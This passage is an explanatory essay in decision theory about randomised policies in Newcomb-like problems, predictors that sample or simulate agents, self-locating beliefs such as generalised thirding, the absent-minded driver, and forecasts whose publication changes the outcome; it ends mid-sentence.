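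If no policy is best, the agent can settle for one that is nearly so. As long as payoffs are bounded, some policy comes within any chosen margin of the least upper bound. In the strict threshold game, any p above 1/2 and up to 0.50001 comes within one cent. This changes policy selection, because the agent must now decide how much loss to tolerate instead of choosing the best policy. The choice of margin is arbitrary, since a smaller one always permits a slightly better policy, but with a one-cent margin the agent loses at most a cent.

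If the agent's coin may be off by 0.001 in either direction, the agent should aim slightly above 0.501 and give up about a dollar, because falling below the threshold, even to 0.4999, would cost it the million.

Uncertainty about the threshold can remove the jump. If the agent thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, then from its point of view the chance of a full box rises steadily from 0 at p = 0.4 to 1 at p = 0.6. Every extra 0.01 of p in that range adds $50,000 in expectation and costs $10, so the best policy is p = 0.6, worth $1,000,400. Cooper and colleagues treat the dependence of the environment on the policy as subjective, and on that reading this ramp is the agent's F, even if the predictor applies a sharp cut-off.

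### Predictors that sample

Many predictors could never see p. They would see only acts, and would have to guess at the policy from those. Neal considers a predictor whose simulations of the agent are imperfect, and who therefore runs three of them and goes with the majority. Suppose that the simulated agents all settle on the same p and differ only in how their coins land. Exactly two of the three take one box with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three do with probability p³. So

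F(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

This is a smooth S-shaped curve with slope 6p(1 − p). The expected payoff peaks where $1,000,000 times the slope equals the $1,000 that two-boxing adds, so p(1 − p) = 1/6,000. The best policy is the larger solution, p ≈ 0.99983. Compared with always one-boxing, the agent gains about 17 cents on average by sometimes taking both boxes, and loses about 8 cents to the risk that two simulated agents do so. Neal puts the policy's expected payoff at $1,000,000.08 and concedes that the extra eight cents may seem underwhelming, but they are enough to show that randomising can beat both pure policies. Randomising helps here because the curve is almost flat near p = 1. If only one simulated agent takes both boxes, the prediction doesn't change, so a little randomness barely lowers the chance of receiving the million.

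The gain grows with the number of samples. For an odd number N = 2m + 1, the slope of the majority predictor's F is

N · C(2m, m) · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ,

where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Setting this equal to 1/1,000 gives the best policy for each N.

| Simulated choices | Best p | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 3 | 0.9998 | $1,000,000.08 |
| 5 | 0.994 | $1,000,004 |
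| 11 | 0.946 | $1,000,045 |
| 101 | 0.703 | $1,000,287 |
| 1,001 | 0.571 | $1,000,426 |

As N grows, the curve steepens around the middle, the best p moves towards 1/2, and its payoff approaches the $1,000,500 of the threshold game. This happens slowly, and increasing the number of samples from 101 to 10,001 only lowers the best p to about 0.524.

Playing p = 1/2 remains a poor choice however large N gets. For every odd N, an agent who tosses a fair coin produces a majority of one-boxing samples exactly half the time, so this policy is worth $500,500. Suppose an agent mistakes a predictor with 1,001 samples for one that reads p and fills the box whenever p is at least 1/2. The agent plays p = 1/2 and earns about half a million dollars less on average than it would have at p = 0.571.

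Sampling softens Nozick's clause in a similar way. If the predictor simulates four choices and fills the box only if all four are one-boxing, then F(p) = p⁴. Always one-boxing is still best, but the agent with p = 0.99 now expects about $960,606, compared with $10 under the exact clause.

An agent can also profit when a predictor that samples its choices fails to detect randomising. In a game that Cooper and colleagues analyse, an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes or buy neither. The predictor puts $3 in the box it expects the agent not to buy. If it expects no purchase, it puts the $3 in a random box, and if it thinks the agent is randomising, it leaves both empty. If the predictor knew the agent's exact probabilities, every purchase would lose money on average, and the best policy would be never to buy. But their predictor samples four choices and detects randomising only when the four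 are not all the same. The best policy is then to buy a box with a probability of about 0.046. The four samples usually contain no purchase, so the predictor usually puts the $3 in a random box, and the agent makes about one cent a game on average.

### What sampling can and cannot produce

Cooper and colleagues prove that a dependence function can arise from N sampled acts exactly when it can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of all the acts, with degree at most N and no negative coefficients. Here those probabilities are p and 1 − p, and the condition applies to both the probability of a full box and the probability of an empty one. The majority predictor's F satisfies the condition despite its −2p³ term, because it can be rewritten as p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

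One half of the proof is almost immediate. Every possible run of samples has a probability such as p²(1 − p), and after each run the predictor fills the box with some nonnegative probability. Multiplying these two probabilities for each run and adding up the products gives the polynomial. For the other half, we multiply any term with fewer than N factors by p + (1 − p), which equals 1, until all the terms have N factors. Dividing the coefficient of pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ by the number of ways in which k of the N samples can be one-boxing then gives the probability with which the predictor should fill the box after seeing k one-boxing samples.

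Their example of a function that fails the test is F(p) = 4p(1 − p), under which the box is certain to contain the million if the agent mixes evenly and certain to be empty if the agent follows either pure policy. At p = 1/2, every run of samples can occur, including one in which all the simulated agents take both boxes, so the predictor must fill the box after that run too. But at p = 0 that run is the only possible one, so the predictor would fill the box when F requires it to be empty.

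More generally, with two acts, a predictor who samples can't be certain of its response to any agent who mixes, unless it responds to everyone the same way. Lowering the peak from 1 to 0.99 makes the function possible again, but the predictor needs at least 99 samples.

Mixing can be worth far more than a few cents when the sampled agent's score depends on the response in a less lopsided way. Cooper and colleagues describe identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who must each cooperate with the other or defect. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea scores 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only Theodora does. On each occasion, Theodora behaves as if she had polled three simulated Dorotheas and followed the majority with probability 5/6. If Dorothea cooperates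 with probability p, Theodora therefore cooperates on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³,

and Dorothea's expected score is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². Always cooperating and always defecting are both worth about 2.08, while cooperating with probability 0.88 is worth about 2.19.

In another version of the story, F(p) is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. This isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of samples reproduces it exactly, but the predictor can approximate it by taking N samples and applying F to the share that cooperate, as if that share were p. Cooper and colleagues show that if F is continuous, the resulting response converges to F uniformly, meaning that the largest gap between them over all values of p shrinks to zero as N grows. They also show that only continuous functions can be approximated this way, since a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous.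 A continuous curve can't follow the threshold predictor's jump from 0 to 1, and is always off by at least about one half somewhere near the jump.

Uniform convergence limits how much an agent can lose by choosing its policy using the approximation instead of the true F. If the approximation is within 0.001 of the true F everywhere, no policy's payoff in Newcomb's problem is off by more than $1,000, and the policy that is best against the approximation earns at most $2,000 less than the true best. Cooper and colleagues prove that as N grows, the best policies for the approximations get arbitrarily close to best policies for the original F. The threshold has no such guarantee, so p = 1/2 can be optimal against one predictor and half a million dollars short against another that almost always responds the same way.

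### Whether real predictors could jump

A predictor that only observes behaviour can't have a sharp threshold, because it can't tell neighbouring policies apart. To distinguish p = 0.5 from p = 0.51 with a 5% risk of error in either direction, it would need to observe about 27,000 choices. To distinguish p = 0.5 from p = 0.5001, it would need about 270 million. Nobody faces Newcomb's problem that often, and the agent's policy would have to stay fixed throughout.

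A predictor might simulate a person instead of observing them, but Neal doubts that the simulation could be exact. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics, one can't copy an unknown physical state without disturbing the original. Nobody yet knows whether the coarser features of a brain are enough to predict its choices. Neal guesses that for some people even a good simulation would have a significant chance of choosing differently from the original, which is why a predictor would run several. If so, a predictor of human beings would be a sampler, with a smooth F.

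Neal points out that one can, by contrast, copy a program's state exactly and run the copy in the same artificial environment. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if the source code reveals the agent's probabilities, a predictor might not need to sample. It could compare p with 1/2 and respond with a true jump.

A predictor that can read the agent's source code doesn't always have a response that jumps. If the program draws its random numbers from a formula whose starting value is in the code, the predictor can work out the act itself without using p. For an agent who doesn't know that starting value, F(p) = p again, which has no jump. A jump at a mixed policy requires that the predictor can read the probabilities but can't predict the random draw, for example because the draw comes from a physical random-number generator outside the program.

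The lack of a best policy matters least in the cases where a jump is most plausible. A program that stores its probabilities to six decimal places has about a million policies to choose from, and a finite set always has a best member. Against the strict threshold, the best policy is p = 0.500001, which is worth $1,000,499.999.

Some agents may not be able to randomise. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) notes that randomising takes effort for humans and that an agent could conceivably have no independent source of randomness. Such an agent can choose only p = 0 or p = 1. At those two points, Nozick's predictor, both threshold predictors and the majority predictor all respond alike, and one-boxing has the higher ex ante expected utility against each of them.

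## Whether single decisions can recover the best policy

A causal decision theorist chooses one act at a time and treats the contents of the boxes as settled. That leads to two-boxing only if the agent is sure that it is facing the real boxes. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the simulated agent seems to face the same choice, and if the simulation is good enough, neither agent can tell which one it is. In the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. An agent that takes seriously the possibility that it is simulated might therefore arrive at the best policy by choosing single acts for their effects, without comparing policies.

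### An agent that may be the simulation

Cooper and colleagues, who credit the idea to Scott Aaronson and several others, start with an agent that thinks it equally likely to be real or simulated. If it is simulated, one-boxing puts the million in the box. If it is real, one-boxing gives up $1,000. One-boxing is therefore ahead by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

and CDT recommends it. The agent still weighs only causal effects. What has changed is its self-locating belief, its belief about which of several places or copies it is. Even a slight doubt is enough, since one-boxing comes out ahead whenever the credence in being simulated is above 1/1,001.

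The argument needs two assumptions that a causal theorist can reject. First, the simulated agent has to care about the money that the real agent receives, because it gets none itself. Second, the agent needs some reason to think that it might be the simulation. Such a reason is hard to find if the predictor only reads DNA, or if the agent can see a detail that would differ in the simulation. Cooper and colleagues mention twins whose choices are closely linked but who can tell which twin they are because their shoes are different colours. They suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that will act exactly as it does, including the predictor's idea of it, even when no simulation runs. This is a large step, because the agent would have to give some credence to being in a place where nobody may be choosing anything.

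The size of the agent's credence in being simulated matters too. The predictor that is right 75% of the time achieves this by simulating the agent if a coin lands tails and filling the box at random if it lands heads. The agent could be making the real choice after heads, making the real choice after tails, or being simulated after tails. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and split it evenly between the two tails situations, so their credence in being simulated is 1/4. "Thirders" give each of the three situations a credence of 1/3. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and must say how likely each result is.

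Generalised thirding extends the thirders' answer to any game. The agent's credence in being at a place is proportional to the expected number of times that it will be there. If #(s) is the number of times that place s comes up in one run of the game, then

P(s) = E[#(s)] / Σ E[#(s′)],

where the sum covers every place at which the agent could be choosing, and the expectations depend on the agent's policy.

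Against the 75% predictor, one-boxing is ahead by $249,250 for a halfer and by about $332,667 for a thirder. Multiplying the thirder's figure by the expected number of choices, 1.5, gives $499,000, which is the slope of U(p) = 251,000 + 499,000p in the ex ante calculation. Similarly, when F(p) = p, multiplying $499,500 by two choices gives $999,000, the slope of U.

The halfer's figure has no such connection, and it can have the wrong sign. Suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.5007, which means it runs the simulation with probability 0.0014. One-boxing is then worth $400 more ex ante than taking both boxes. A halfer has a credence of 0.0007 in being simulated, so they calculate that one-boxing is about $299 worse and take both boxes. A thirder calculates that one-boxing is about $399 better.

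### The absent-minded driver

The structure of this problem doesn't require a predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. His exit is the second one on the highway, and taking it is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The intersections look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. If he continues at each intersection with probability p, then

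U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

Suppose the driver planned always to continue, but reconsiders when he reaches an intersection. Under that plan he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than the 1 he gets from continuing. Yet he has learned nothing, since he always knew that he would reach an intersection. And if he is the sort of driver who exits, he must be at the first intersection, where exiting gives him 0, the worst payoff.

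Randomising doesn't remove the conflict by itself. If the driver continues with probability p = 2/3, he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips in three. Generalised thirding, which Piccione and Rubinstein call consistent belief, therefore gives the first intersection a credence of 3/5. Given that credence, if he reconsiders his policy for this intersection and any later one, the best probability of continuing is 1/3. The only policy he wouldn't want to change on reconsidering is to continue with probability 4/9, and its expected payoff in advance is only about 1.19.

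He can instead decide only whether to turn at the intersection he is at, assuming he continues with probability 2/3 at the other one.

| Act now | If this is the first intersection (credence 3/5) | If this is the second (credence 2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Both acts are worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in every decision problem of this kind, an ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable if the agent has consistent beliefs and treats its choices at other places as fixed.

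They had no firm view on which way of reviewing the plan is correct, and found some appeal in both. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argued that there is no paradox, because the considerations at the planning stage differ from those on the road without making the two stages inconsistent. CDT favours the narrow question, because turning the wheel at one intersection does not cause the driver to turn it at the other.

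The result depends on thirding. A halfer who continues with probability 2/3 has credence 2/3 that they are at the first intersection. Exiting then looks worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so the halfer departs from the best policy.

Piccione and Rubinstein add that a halfer can lose money on bets. Suppose a coin toss puts a driver on a road with one intersection or a road with two, and he always drives on. At each intersection, someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if he is on the shorter road and costs $1 if he is on the longer one. A halfer accepts every time, so he wins $1.10 on half of his trips and loses $2 on the other half. A thirder, whose credence in the shorter road is 1/3, declines.

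Thirding works because it gives the causal gain from an act the same sign as the slope of ex ante utility U in the direction of that act. Suppose the agent shifts a small probability ε towards an act a everywhere it chooses. The chance that this alters two choices in the same run is of order ε², which is negligible when ε is small. The change in U is therefore ε times a sum over places of the expected number of visits to each place multiplied by the gain from doing a there once. Dividing that sum by the expected total number of choices turns the expected visits into thirding credences, and the result is the gain that a causal decision theorist expects from a. At the best policy no such slope is positive, so no act has a positive causal gain.

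### Dependence without copies

The driver's two choices follow the same policy exactly. A predictor, or a relative who thinks much as the agent does, may respond to the policy in a more complicated way. In Cooper and colleagues' general setting, a game passes through a series of states, and at each state one "dependant" acts. Each dependant j has a dependence function Fⱼ. The real agent is normally one of the dependants, and its function returns the policy unchanged. The dependants draw their acts independently, and the final state determines the agent's utility.

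The example of the twins Dorothea and Theodora illustrates the self-locating beliefs. Theodora behaves as if she polled three simulated Dorotheas for each of her two decisions. On this model there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so generalised thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation.

Suppose she expects to cooperate with probability p. As a simulation, she affects the poll only if the other two votes are split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). In that case, her cooperating raises the probability that Theodora cooperates on that occasion from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, which has probability F(p), and it is then worth 3. Multiplying these together gives 4p(1 − p)F(p). As the real Dorothea, she loses 2 by cooperating. The overall causal gain from cooperating is

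(6/7) · 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) · 2.

| Probability of cooperating | Causal gain from cooperating | Ratifiable? | Ex ante expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.29 | Yes | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 0 | Yes | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 0 | Yes | 2.19 |
| 1 | −0.29 | No | 2.08 |

Three policies pass the test, including the best policy, at about 0.88, and the worst available, at about 0.36.

Polls of simulated agents can produce only some dependence functions. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose "generalised generalised thirding", which works for any F that is differentiable, meaning it has a well-defined slope at every policy. The agent weights each dependant by how strongly its behaviour responds to a small change in the agent's policy, rather than counting simulations.

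They apply it to a version of the story in which medication makes Dorothea choose at random one time in five, and Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). Suitable weights are 0.8 for Dorothea's own decision and 2 for each of Theodora's two decisions, so Dorothea's credence in being herself is 0.8/4.8, or 1/6. If she is in Theodora's place, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. If she is herself, she loses 2 by cooperating. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, whatever p is. Always cooperating is the only ratifiable policy here, and it is also the best one.

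The theorem behind these examples covers every differentiable F. Write ∂U/∂a for the rate at which ex ante expected utility changes as the agent's policy shifts towards always doing a. Under these beliefs, a policy is ratifiable if and only if

∂U/∂a ≤ 0 for every act a.

In other words, no small shift of probability towards any act raises ex ante utility at a positive rate. The best policy always satisfies this condition, so a causal decision theorist with suitable beliefs can endorse it.

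It is less clear whether anyone should have these beliefs. Dorothea's credence of 5/6 in being at one of Theodora's decisions doesn't correspond to the number of simulations, and other weights would work equally well. Cooper and colleagues do require that self-locating beliefs not depend on the agent's utilities, which prevents anyone from choosing the beliefs game by game to get the answer they want. But to work out the weights, the agent needs to know the slope of F, and an agent that knows F could usually calculate U and pick the best policy directly. The theorem reconciles causal reasoning with the best policy, but it doesn't offer a way to find that policy with less information.

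The simulated agent must also be choosing an act, not a whole policy. Cooper and colleagues show that the best policy isn't always ratifiable if the simulated agent instead sets the probabilities that the predictor reads from source code, and the predictor applies F to them. Their example is the game where the agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes and the predictor puts $3 in the box it expects the agent not to buy. When the best policy buys a box, it picks the same one, say box 1, about 79% of the time. The real agent would do better to buy box 2, which the predictor fills more often. The simulated agent would also do better to choose box 2, because the money would then go into box 1, which the real agent usually buys. Both considerations count against the best policy, so it isn't ratifiable on this model.

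### What else the condition lets through

Dorothea's ex ante utility is lowest at p ≈ 0.36. The slope there is zero, so an agent that considers one act at a time sees no difference between cooperating and defecting, even though a small shift of ε in either direction would raise utility by an amount of order ε². A stricter test could exclude this policy by rejecting any policy that a small shift would improve. It wouldn't exclude always defecting, which is better than every policy near it. To move from there to p ≈ 0.88 in small steps, Dorothea would first have to accept worse policies. If she expects to defect, her beliefs are accurate and she has no causal reason to do anything else, although she could have had a utility of 2.19 instead of 2.08.

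Games with several observations have the same weakness. In the coin game with $10 and $20, for example, asking for $10 on both sides satisfies the condition.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, compare CDT paired with generalised thirding to EDT paired with "generalised double halving". The EDT agent assumes that if it changes its probabilities at one place, it also changes them at every place that looks the same, but it treats its choices on other observations as fixed. Each pairing corresponds to a different kind of point on the graph of U.

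| What the agent evaluates | Policies that pass | Difficulty of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| The whole policy | Those with the highest U anywhere | NP-hard |
| All choices made on the same observation (EDT, double halving) | Those that no change for a single observation would improve | NP-hard |
| One choice at one place (CDT, thirding) | Those with no positive slope | CLS-complete |

Every policy that passes in one row also passes in the rows below it. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) extends this ordering to games with several players. When there is only one observation, the same policies pass in the top two rows. An evidential Dorothea would therefore compare the values of p directly and choose 0.88, and an evidential driver would choose 2/3.

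The driver's other answer, exiting with probability 5/9, comes from mixing the two approaches. Like an evidential theorist, he supposes that his decision applies at both intersections, but he weights the intersections by thirding, which already counts the longer trips twice.

The last column gives a reason to settle for less than the best policy. No known method solves every NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding the best policy is this hard because U is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, and Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial can be the U of some game with imperfect recall. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) therefore treats solving these games as equivalent, in theory, to maximising polynomials. CLS is a class of search problems in which some quantity improves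 continuously until the search stops. These problems may also be hard in some cases, but hill-climbing methods apply to them, so an agent that keeps making small improvements can often find a policy that passes the causal test even when the best policy is too hard to find.

### When single choices are enough

Choosing one act at a time is safe if the effect of each choice is the same whatever the agent does elsewhere. This holds when U is affine in all of the agent's probabilities, meaning that it is linear apart from a constant, as in the symmetric version of counterfactual mugging, where U = 4,950x + 4,950y. A change that helps at one policy then helps at every policy, so the agent can reach the best policy through single changes without ever lowering U.

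A weaker property is local affineness, which an environment has if, in each situation, the probability of each possible next observation is an affine function of the agent's policy. One can then say how much a choice in one situation influences what happens in another without specifying the rest of the policy.

Locally affine environments take far fewer numbers to describe than general ones. The agent from earlier acts ten times, with a yes-or-no signal between one act and the next, so it has 1,023 situations and 2¹⁰²³ pure policies. In general, each of those policies could give the next signal a different probability. In a locally affine environment, 1,024 numbers determine that probability for every policy in any one situation, one for each of the agent's 1,023 choices plus a constant. A signal follows in only 511 of the situations, because none comes after the last act, so the whole environment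 takes about half a million numbers to describe.

Local affineness doesn't guarantee that U is affine. In the game with the monster, the agent attacks with probability p and the monster is prepared with the same probability, so both probabilities are affine in p. But an attack succeeds only if the monster is unprepared, so the probability of a successful attack is p(1 − p), and U = 0.5 + 0.5p − p² is quadratic. Its slope, 0.5 − 2p, is positive below p = 1/4 and negative above it. An agent that expects to attack less than a quarter of the time therefore has a reason to attack, and one that expects to attack more often has a reason not to. These reasons balance at p = 1/4, which is the best policy because U has only one peak.

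If an environment isn't affine, the agent can approximate it with its tangent at the policy it expects to follow, then choose whatever the tangent favours. A causal decision theorist with thirding beliefs in effect does this too, and both approaches have the same limitation, because the tangent is accurate only near that policy.

Some tangents give impossible probabilities far from the policy where they are taken. Suppose that a reward arrives only if the agent performs a prescribed act in all 1,023 situations. The probability of the reward is the product of 1,023 probabilities. At the prescribed policy, the slope in each of them is 1, so the tangent gives the reward a probability of 1 − 1,023 = −1,022 when the agent deviates everywhere. An affine environment can't contain such a reward, because the sizes of all the influences on an event must add up to at most 1 to keep its probability between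 0 and 1 for every policy. One event therefore can't depend heavily on what the agent would do in each of a thousand situations.

### The poisoned wine

The theorems about causal agents assume that the dependants randomise independently of one another and that F has a slope. Cooper and colleagues show that the theorems need both assumptions.

A simpler version of the game, with two boxes that cost $1 each, illustrates the role of independence. The predictor runs one simulation of the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulated agent doesn't buy, or in a random box if it buys neither. If the real and simulated agents use independent coins, the best policy is to always buy, choosing either box with equal probability, for an average profit of 50 cents. CDT with generalised thirding also recommends this. If they share the same coin, they always pick the same box, the real agent always finds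 it empty, and the best policy is never to buy. But an agent that expects never to buy also expects the $3 to be in a random box. If it is real, buying either box then gains 50 cents on average. If it is simulated, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't buy. It therefore has a reason to buy unless it is certain of being simulated.

The problem case for discontinuous dependence functions involves a demon who, the day before the agent decides, poisons the wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0 and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. If the agent drinks with probability p, the probability that the wine is poisoned, F(p), is 0 when p = 0 and 1 for every p above 0. The expected utility is therefore U(p) = −100p, and p = 0 is the unique best policy.

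Suppose the agent expects never to drink (p = 0). It might be the demon's simulation, in which case its choice changes nothing of value, because the real agent will leave the wine alone whether or not the demon poisons it. It might be the real agent with good wine, in which case drinking is worth 1 more than abstaining. It can't be the real agent with poisoned wine, because that never happens when p = 0. Drinking is therefore better in one possible case and no worse in the other, so the best policy, never drinking, is not ratifiable.

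Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief can always make the best policy ratifiable if it satisfies two conditions. The first is that beliefs are "faithful". Whenever an exact copy of the agent exists with positive probability, the agent must give some credence to being that copy, and must think that if it is the copy, choosing an act makes that act more likely than choosing any other would. The second is that beliefs are "non-fanciful", meaning that the agent gives no credence to being in places it would never reach under the policy it expects to follow. Generalised generalised thirding satisfies both conditions wherever it applies.

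Without faithfulness, the agent could be certain that it is the simulation. Never drinking would then be ratifiable, but only because the agent would be indifferent between its acts. The agent would also have to rule out being the real agent, even though the real agent certainly exists.

Giving up the other condition looks more promising. Let g be the agent's credence that it is real and the wine is good, and b its credence that it is real and the wine is poisoned. Drinking then has an expected gain of g − 100b, so never drinking is ratifiable as long as b is at least one hundredth of g. If poisoned wine were worth −0.01 instead of −100, never drinking would still be the best policy, but b would have to be at least a hundred times g for it to be ratifiable. Because the beliefs may not depend on the utilities, they can make never drinking ratifiable for every penalty only if g = 0. An agent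 that expects to abstain would then have to be certain that, if it is real, the wine is poisoned, even though expecting to abstain gives it every reason to think the wine is good.

Cooper and colleagues also have an argument that uses neither condition. Two copies of an agent each choose 0 or 1, and the chance that each picks 1 is a step function of the policy's parameter p. With four steps, the chance is p rounded down to a multiple of 1/4. The agent gets 0 if neither copy picks 1, 1 if one of them does, and u if both do. Every p from 0.5 up to 0.75 produces the same behaviour, which is best for every u between −0.67 and 0.4. A mixed policy like this is ratifiable across that range only if the two acts have equal expected value at every u in it. If the agent's credence that the other copy picks 1 is q, picking 1 instead of 0 gains 1 − 2q + qu, which for any given q can be zero at only one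 value of u.

The agent can avoid this problem only by believing that its choice has no effect on what it does. Every mixed policy is then ratifiable, so the test cannot distinguish between them. The argument holds for steps of any size, even though a staircase with enough steps comes arbitrarily close to the line F(p) = p, for which generalised thirding works.

With a demon that samples, the causal agent has no such trouble. If the demon draws N independent choices from the agent's policy and poisons the wine if any of them is to drink, then

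U(p) = p[101(1 − p)ᴺ − 100].

For small p this is approximately p(1 − 101Np), so the best probability of drinking is about 1/(202N), which gives an expected value of about 1/(404N). With N = 1 the best p is exactly 1/202. If the agent is real, the wine is good with probability 201/202, and drinking gains 1/2 on average. If the agent is simulated, drinking poisons the wine, which costs 101 if the real agent then drinks. The real agent drinks with probability 1/202, so the expected cost is also 1/2. Generalised thirding gives equal credence to being real and being simulated, so the gain and cost cancel, and the best policy is ratifiable.

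As N grows, the best p tends to 0, with N times p staying at about 1/202. The balance persists because the additional simulations make up for the smaller chance that the real agent drinks. At p = 0, the simulated agents lose their reason to abstain, because no real agent will drink what they poison. Never drinking is therefore the limit of ratifiable policies but is not ratifiable itself.

The discontinuity does little harm if the agent only mistakes one demon for the other. An agent that plays the best policy for N = 1,000 against the exact demon loses about 0.0005 on average. An agent that is sure it is real has a greater problem, because it has no ratifiable policy against the exact demon. If it expects to abstain, it has a reason to drink, and if it expects any chance of drinking, it has a reason to abstain.

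## Predictions the agent can see and contradict

In the poisoned wine case, the predictor's response to the agent jumps. The agent's response to the predictor can also jump if the agent sees the prediction, or something that reveals it, before acting. The standard example is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The agent sees $1,000 in the small box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in the large one. In one version, the predictor fills the large box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box, so the agent can see whether it was predicted to one-box or two-box.

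A pure policy now specifies one act for a full box and one for an empty box, so there are four pure policies. We test whether a prediction could be correct about a policy by supposing that the predictor makes it, working out what the agent then sees, and checking whether the agent acts as predicted.

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Predictions that come true | Payoff if the predictor is right |
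|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| One box | Two boxes | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | Neither | None possible |

The agent in the last row is a contrarian. If the predictor expects one-boxing, it fills the large box and the agent takes both boxes. If it expects two-boxing, it leaves the large box empty and the agent takes only that box. Even perfect knowledge of this policy wouldn't help the predictor, because whichever prediction it makes will be false. A bystander who knows the policy and sees that the box is full can be certain that the agent will take both. So the act is predictable, but not by a predictor whose prediction determines what the agent sees.

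Few people would want to be this contrarian, who walks away from $1,000 whenever the large box is empty. But the game is described as having a highly accurate predictor, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that a contrarian makes that description false. Even a purely statistical description would be false, such as that the box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box and empty in 99% of those where it takes two.

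### Announced probabilities

Suppose the predictor can announce any probability q that the agent will take one box. The announcement is correct if q is a fixed point of the agent's response rule r, meaning that q = r(q). The number of fixed points depends on the rule.

| Response rule | Correct announcements |
|---|---|
| r(q) = 0 if q > 1/2, otherwise 1 | None |
| r(q) = 1 − q | 1/2 |
| r(q) = 1 if q > 1/2, otherwise 0 | 0 and 1 |
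| r(q) = 3q² − 2q³ | 0, 1/2 and 1 |
| r(q) = q | All |

The top two rules both go against the announcement, but only the one with a jump makes every forecast wrong. The philosopher Michael Scriven seems to have overlooked this difference in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He argues that people who want to prove a predictor wrong can falsify a forecast of probabilities as easily as a forecast of a single act. If the predictor expects a certain kind of choice 30% of the time, they make it 70% of the time, and so on for other percentages. This is the rule r(q) = 1 − q, and it fails against a forecast of 50%. To falsify that forecast as well, they need a rule that jumps, such as always making the choice when the forecast is 50% or less and never making it otherwise.

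With transparent boxes, though, Scriven's recipe is enough to make any prediction wrong. The box can only be full or empty, so the predictor can announce only 1 or 0, and neither is a fixed point of r(q) = 1 − q.

### Forecasts that come true once published

Economists met this problem before decision theorists did. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that correct economic forecasting is impossible because an authoritative forecast changes the economic activity it describes. Two papers replied in 1954 that a forecaster can allow for the forecast's own effect. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, considered forecasts of prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon considered forecasts of elections.

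Suppose that farmers plant more wheat when they expect a higher price, so that if they all expect a price of P dollars, the price at harvest is 12 − P/2 dollars. Without a published forecast, they expect $10, and the price will be $7. A forecaster who privately predicts $7 will be right. If the forecaster publishes that prediction and the farmers believe it, they plant less and the price is $8.50. If the forecaster publishes $8 instead and they believe it, the price is $8. In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, $7 is the correct private prediction and $8 is the correct public one.

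Such a forecast always exists if the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast and both stay within the same fixed limits. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which has a short proof in one dimension. Suppose r is continuous and maps the numbers from 0 to 1 into the same range. The gap r(q) − q is r(0) at q = 0, which can't be negative, and r(1) − 1 at q = 1, which can't be positive. Because the gap is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in that range, and at that point q = r(q).

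*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), explains the same argument with a pencil. If a square has its rising diagonal drawn in, nobody can draw a line from the left edge to the right edge, staying inside the square, without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil. The contrarian's graph runs along the top edge as far as q = 1/2 and then jumps to the bottom edge, so it gets past the diagonal without touching it.

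Brouwer's full theorem covers continuous functions from any compact convex set in finitely many dimensions to itself. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The theorem therefore also applies to a forecast of several numbers, such as the vote shares of five parties.

The correct public forecast can be far from the private one. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an election in which a confident forecast persuades the favourite's supporters to stay at home. If the favourite would win with probability p in the absence of a forecast, publishing q changes the probability to

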